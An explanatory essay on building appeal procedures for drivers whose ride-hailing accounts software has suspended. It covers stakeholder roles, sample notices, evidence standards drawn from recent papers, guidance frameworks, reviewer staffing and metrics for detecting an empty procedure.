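When listing the people affected, a designer should consider mistakes in both directions. A designer who considers only wrongful suspensions will list the driver and the driver's family but miss the passengers and pedestrians whom a wrongful clearance endangers.

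For the second step, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a useful process for outside experts to examine an AI system and how an organisation built it. It includes a matrix that gives each group, from the organisation's leaders to affected communities, a level of involvement at each stage of the system's life. The team tried the process on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the team calls them early evidence and does not claim to have shown that a better process produces better outcomes.

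Their stages cover building and running a system. The table below adapts the idea to suspensions by adding a column for the individual case.

| | When the company writes its rules | During this review | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Takes part through representatives | Receives notice, gives evidence, contests | Receives reasons and back pay, can ask for a second review |
| Passenger | Comments through a passenger panel | Answers the reviewer's questions | Learns that the review is over, can send new facts once |
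| Family | No separate part | Gives evidence if the driver asks | Hears from the driver |
| Other drivers | Take part through representatives | No part | Get their accounts back if the same fault closed them |
| Union | Negotiates the rules | Acts for the driver if asked | Receives figures on all reviews |
| Analyst | Reports faults | Decides | Logs the cause of any error |
| Company lawyer | Checks the rules against the law | Advises | Checks the compensation |

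Nobody outside the company votes on individual cases, so one named person remains responsible for each decision. Outsiders have the most influence over the rules, which they could exercise through a joint committee like the one at Just Eat in Spain. The passenger has a larger role than companies usually offer, but cannot keep the account closed by objecting.

### Two notices about one complaint

The driver's notice might read:

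> We suspended your account at 9:52 p.m. on Friday 6 November. Software made this decision, and no person has looked at your case yet. A passenger reported this evening that your car smelled of alcohol, which under our safety rules can be a sign that a driver has been drinking. The report is our only evidence so far. Dana, a reviewer who can reopen your account, will call you tomorrow between 10 a.m. and noon. You can pick another time or reply in writing, in any language. She will decide by Monday evening and send you her reasons. Useful evidence includes dashcam video, photos of the car, and a breath test if you can get one tonight. We will pay for the test, but please don't drive to it. You can also read our file on this evening and tell us what is wrong in it. A lawyer, a union or a friend can respond for you. If you disagree with Dana's decision, you have 30 days to ask for a different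 reviewer, who will reply within 14 days. If we made a mistake, we will pay the fares you lost. Asking for a review will not affect your rating or your trips. Please do not contact any passenger about this.

The notice mentions the breath test because that evidence disappears overnight. It also says software made the decision, because a driver who believes a person has already reviewed the case may see little point in replying.

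The passenger receives a shorter message:

> Thank you for reporting your trip on Friday evening. We are looking into it, and we will not match you with this driver again. What did you notice apart from the smell? Where in the car was it strongest? Please answer by Sunday evening if you can. You don't have to. We do not give drivers your name, your address or the text of your report. The driver will know that a passenger reported a smell of alcohol that evening, and may guess that it was you. If the driver contacts you, tell us here. If you feel in danger, call the police. We will write again when the review is over. We cannot share details about the driver.

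The notice to the driver leaves out the passenger's name, the trip, the pick-up point and the wording of the report to protect the passenger. The driver may still guess who complained, so the message to the passenger includes a warning about this, and the company should hide the passenger's address before it sends the driver's notice.

The message to the passenger protects the driver by leaving out the suspension, the driver's explanation and any earlier complaints. A passenger who knew about the suspension could post about it online and name the driver, and a sober driver would have no good way to respond. But without these details, the passenger cannot tell whether the company took the report seriously. The company could help a little by publishing how many reports of alcohol lead to closed accounts.

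The questions to the passenger don't mention a spilled drink, because that might lead an honest passenger to agree just to be helpful and would tell a dishonest one what to deny. An answer such as "the back seat was wet and smelled sour" helps the driver more because nobody suggested it.

### Enough to start a review, or enough to reverse the decision?

The driver needs to know how strong the evidence has to be. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two standards. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, and that is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision.

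They use the triggering standard to judge counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if she had earned $5,000 more. Our driver might learn that the account would have stayed open if the complaint had not mentioned alcohol. That explanation is enough to start a review, because it suggests that the software reacted to a single word, but not enough to reverse the suspension, since the word may have been accurate. A video of a passenger spilling beer an hour earlier would come much closer to justifying a reversal.

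A company can exploit the fact that many counterfactuals are true at once. The driver's account might also have stayed open with a slightly higher rating, so a company that would rather not discuss its alcohol rule can mention only the rating. Listing every counterfactual doesn't solve this, because the number grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. Three features, alone and in combination, give seven counterfactuals to check, and ten give 1,023.

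Huang and Grote would instead let people ask the software a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the subject, the law and the statistics. The limit makes it harder to copy the model or extract other people's data from it. They don't suggest a number, whereas Stewart's proposed right to test software allows 50 attempts. They also exclude decisions in which a person has the final say, so their account applies better to the automatic suspension than to Dana's ruling.

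For errors in the data, they recommend the much simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether they are correct. In their example, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would alert her to the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. This is why the driver's notice links to the file.

The ride-hailing company should set a very low standard for triggering a review. A driver's statement, "I had not been drinking", should be enough, because requiring video before anyone opens the case would shut out drivers without a camera. The standard for overturning a decision needs more thought.

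### What the formal account computes

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to define when evidence should reverse a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. For our driver, let y be 1 if the driver had been drinking and 0 if not. Let x be the true facts of the kind the software uses, and p(x) the real probability that y is 1 given those facts. The company suspends drivers above a threshold τ. The paper distinguishes:

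- the normatively correct decision, which is to suspend if y = 1;
- the epistemically correct decision, which is to suspend if p(x) > τ;
- the actual decision, which is to suspend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the software's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

A decision is normatively contestable if it gets the driver's conduct wrong, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the true facts and probabilities support. Suppose the threshold for suspension, τ, is 0.8, which follows if a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a wrongful clearance. The software estimates a 0.98 probability that our driver had been drinking, but only 85% of drivers with such a complaint actually had been. The suspension is epistemically correct because 0.85 is still above 0.8, but it is normatively contestable because our driver was sober. Better software would make the same mistake with the same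 facts.

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, including incorrect data and "overruling evidence". Incorrect data justifies a reversal if the corrected record would have led to a different decision, for example because the complaint was about another car. Overruling evidence is a fact that the software never considered. If the video lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.10, the company must reopen the account under its own threshold.

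The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from, and different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about some people. Suppose the company trains 100 such models, of which 70 would suspend the driver and 30 would not. The paper's estimate is the smaller share:

min(70/100, 30/100) = 0.30.

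At least 30% of the models are wrong about this driver, because the 30 models are wrong if the facts support a suspension and the 70 are wrong if they don't. A small number of models tends to understate the disagreement. If the company drew only two models at random from a large pool with the same 70–30 split, the estimate would average 21%.

The 30% describes a model picked at random, and the company has already picked one. It is not the probability that the driver was sober, or even that this suspension was a mistake. A high figure is therefore a good reason to start a review, but a weaker reason to reverse a suspension than the paper suggests. The figure can be zero even for an innocent driver, because 100 models trained on the same one-sided complaints may all make the same error, so a low figure is no reason to refuse a review.

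Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that when a counterfactual seems unreasonable, it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the person's case. In a toy example adapted from theirs, applicants with a score of x repay a loan with probability x, and the bank should lend to anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model approves scores between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that the bank would have approved her at 0.26, and rightly thinks that two people so similar should get the same answer. But the model's mistake was to approve applicants at 0.26, and it was right to refuse her.

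Another of their theorems is that taking more evidence into account never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker knows the true probabilities. This supports hearing people, but the proof works for a threshold of 0.5 and not for every threshold. For example, if 85 of 100 suspended drivers had been drinking and the threshold is 0.8, the company keeps all 100 suspended and makes 15 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into 50 drivers who had all been drinking and 50 of whom 35 had. The second group's probability is 0.7, so the company clears all 50 and makes 35 mistakes. By the company's own weights, the new evidence still reduces the harm from 6,000 units (15 wrongful suspensions at 400 each) to 3,500 (35 wrongful clearances at 100 each).

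The threshold also determines how convincing the driver must be. Dana starts with a 0.85 probability that the driver was drunk, or odds of about 5.7 to 1. Suppose a photo of a wet back seat is three times as likely if the driver was sober. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 0.65, which is below the threshold, so she should reopen the account. Many people will find that too lenient for drunk driving. If the company weighs both errors equally, the threshold is 0.5 and the photo alone isn't enough. The company should write down its choice, because otherwise each reviewer will apply her own.

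Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. But their model includes only the individual and the decision-maker, not the passenger. They also leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the parties' interests conflict.

### What published guidance leaves open

Designers have fairly little published guidance on this. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a set of questions for assessing the risks of AI systems, reports that most frameworks for responsible AI do not explicitly address people's ability to challenge decisions, though some cover it indirectly under transparency or fairness.

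Alfrink and colleagues drew on earlier research to develop Contestable AI by Design, a framework for systems that are "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout their lives. It lists five features of such systems and six practices for developing them. The features include explanations, human review on request, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The same group later acknowledged in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) that nobody had validated the framework and that it lacked examples practitioners could readily apply.

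The framework includes a role for third parties who act for decision subjects or monitor the system, such as unions and regulators. It also calls for people who are indirectly affected to have a say during development. But it doesn't specify whether our passenger may contest the reopening of the driver's account, or how a reviewer should choose between the passenger's and driver's versions of the evening.

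The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with a playbook of suggested actions. NIST asks organisations to set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. *Measure*, the part of the playbook on measurement, suggests analysing the type, rate and results of appeals, how many people give feedback, and whether people know they can. NIST is revising the framework.

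Oregon's state government has turned these provisions into a simple test in its *User feedback mechanism* (2026). Before an agency continues using an AI tool, the person responsible for the tool should be able to say that a human will see any problem someone flags and that repeated problems will lead to changes in the system. Oregon is still working out further requirements for higher-risk uses.

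NIST's provisions cover passengers and other drivers as members of affected communities, but let the organisation decide how much influence they have. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objected to a 2022 draft, arguing that such communities need more than a "consultative" role. The playbook still has organisations consult them "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". It also doesn't explain what to do when two affected people want opposite outcomes.

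ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It would help with the first step of the procedure, because a proper assessment of the suspension software should identify passengers, families and night drivers. Because it deals with a system's effects, it does not give the passenger a part in a particular review, and a company could assess the risk to passengers thoroughly without consulting any of them.

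### Five reviewers for 800 cases

A procedure also needs enough staff. Suppose the company suspends 10,000 accounts a month and 8% of the drivers contest their suspensions. At 45 minutes each, those 800 reviews take 600 hours. If each reviewer has 120 productive hours a month, the company needs five reviewers.

Five is the minimum, because it leaves no time to catch up after a busy week. It also covers only contested cases. Calling all 10,000 drivers for ten minutes each would take another 1,667 hours, or about 14 more people, so the company might reserve calls for complaints like the one about alcohol, where the answer is probably not in the file.

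If contests double to 1,600 a month, the company needs ten reviewers. With only five, 800 more cases go unread each month. If the reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a driver who contests two weeks after the increase waits about two weeks, and one who contests three months after it waits about three months. The company could instead halve the time spent on each case, but hurried reviewers make more mistakes.

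Before the company does either, it should find out why contests doubled. Perhaps 500 of the extra 800 come from a new version of the software that treats every mention of beer as a sign of drunk driving. Reviewing a random 40 of them takes 30 hours. If 36 of those suspensions turn out to be wrong, the company can switch off the rule and reopen the other accounts, unless there is separate evidence against the driver. This saves up to 345 hours of review. It also reinstates perhaps 45 drivers who had been drinking, so the company should closely watch new complaints about the reinstated drivers.

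Among the remaining cases, those in which somebody may be in danger while the account stays open come first. For drivers who are already suspended, the company can compare cases by how much wrongful loss an hour of review is likely to end. The figures in this example are invented.

| Case | Lost fares per day | Chance that the suspension is wrong | Review time | Expected wrongful loss per day, per hour of review |
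|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time driver with a clear video | €86 | 60% | 15 minutes | €206 |
| Part-time driver with a clear video | €20 | 60% | 15 minutes | €48 |
| Full-time driver with only a written account | €86 | 20% | 45 minutes | €23 |

The full-time driver with a video should go first. But a company that always follows this ranking will never reach the driver without a camera while the queue is growing. It could reserve two of the five reviewers for the oldest cases, whatever their score. In cases with little risk to anyone, the company could also reopen an account automatically once it misses its own deadline, so that it bears the consequences of having too few staff.

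Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a similar problem at banks, where anti-money-laundering teams face large numbers of alerts. He suggests that automating the low-priority ones can free staff for critical cases. The ride-hailing company could let software reopen an account when the record plainly belongs to another car. It should not let software reject a driver's challenge, because software would then have decided against the driver twice without a person looking at the case.

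### Measures that would expose an empty procedure

A company can follow all nine steps on paper and still give drivers almost no chance. Five figures would make this visible.

| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people reached | Drivers who opened the notice or took the call before the deadline, out of all suspended drivers | The company sends every notice, but drivers open few of them |
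| Contest rate by group | Contests per 100 drivers reached, by language, working hours and area | One group hardly ever contests |
| Time to decision | Days from the suspension to the answer, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | A good average hides drivers who wait for months |
| Overturn rate | Changed decisions out of all reviews, for each reviewer and each rule | Almost no changes, or very different rates for similar cases |
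| Repeated errors | Reversals whose cause a reviewer had already reported | The same cause appears month after month |

The time to decision should start at the suspension, because a driver who spends ten days looking for the appeal form loses fares on those days too. If one group of drivers rarely contests suspensions, its members may have received fewer wrongful ones or may not have understood the notice, and the only way to find out is to examine their cases.

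The overturn rate is the easiest figure to misread. Suppose reviewers change 5% of the 800 contested decisions, restoring 40 accounts. The company may present this as proof that its software is right 95% of the time. Its best reviewers then spend 75 hours examining a random 100 of the 9,200 uncontested suspensions and find that ten were wrong. This suggests about 920 wrongful suspensions a month among drivers who never complained, or somewhere between 500 and 1,600 given the small sample. Review would then correct about 4% of the mistakes at most. The ordinary reviewers may also be missing errors, since they overturned only 5% of contested suspensions while the best reviewers found errors in 10% of uncontested ones, and drivers who contest usually have stronger cases than those who don't.

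A very high overturn rate is also a bad sign. If reviewers reverse 80% of the suspensions under one rule, they are doing their job, but the rule is probably faulty and the company is making drivers correct its errors one at a time. Tracking repeated errors shows whether anyone acts on what the reviewers find. If Dana reported the spilled beer problem in November and the software is still suspending drivers over spilled beer in February, the company fails the second half of Oregon's test.
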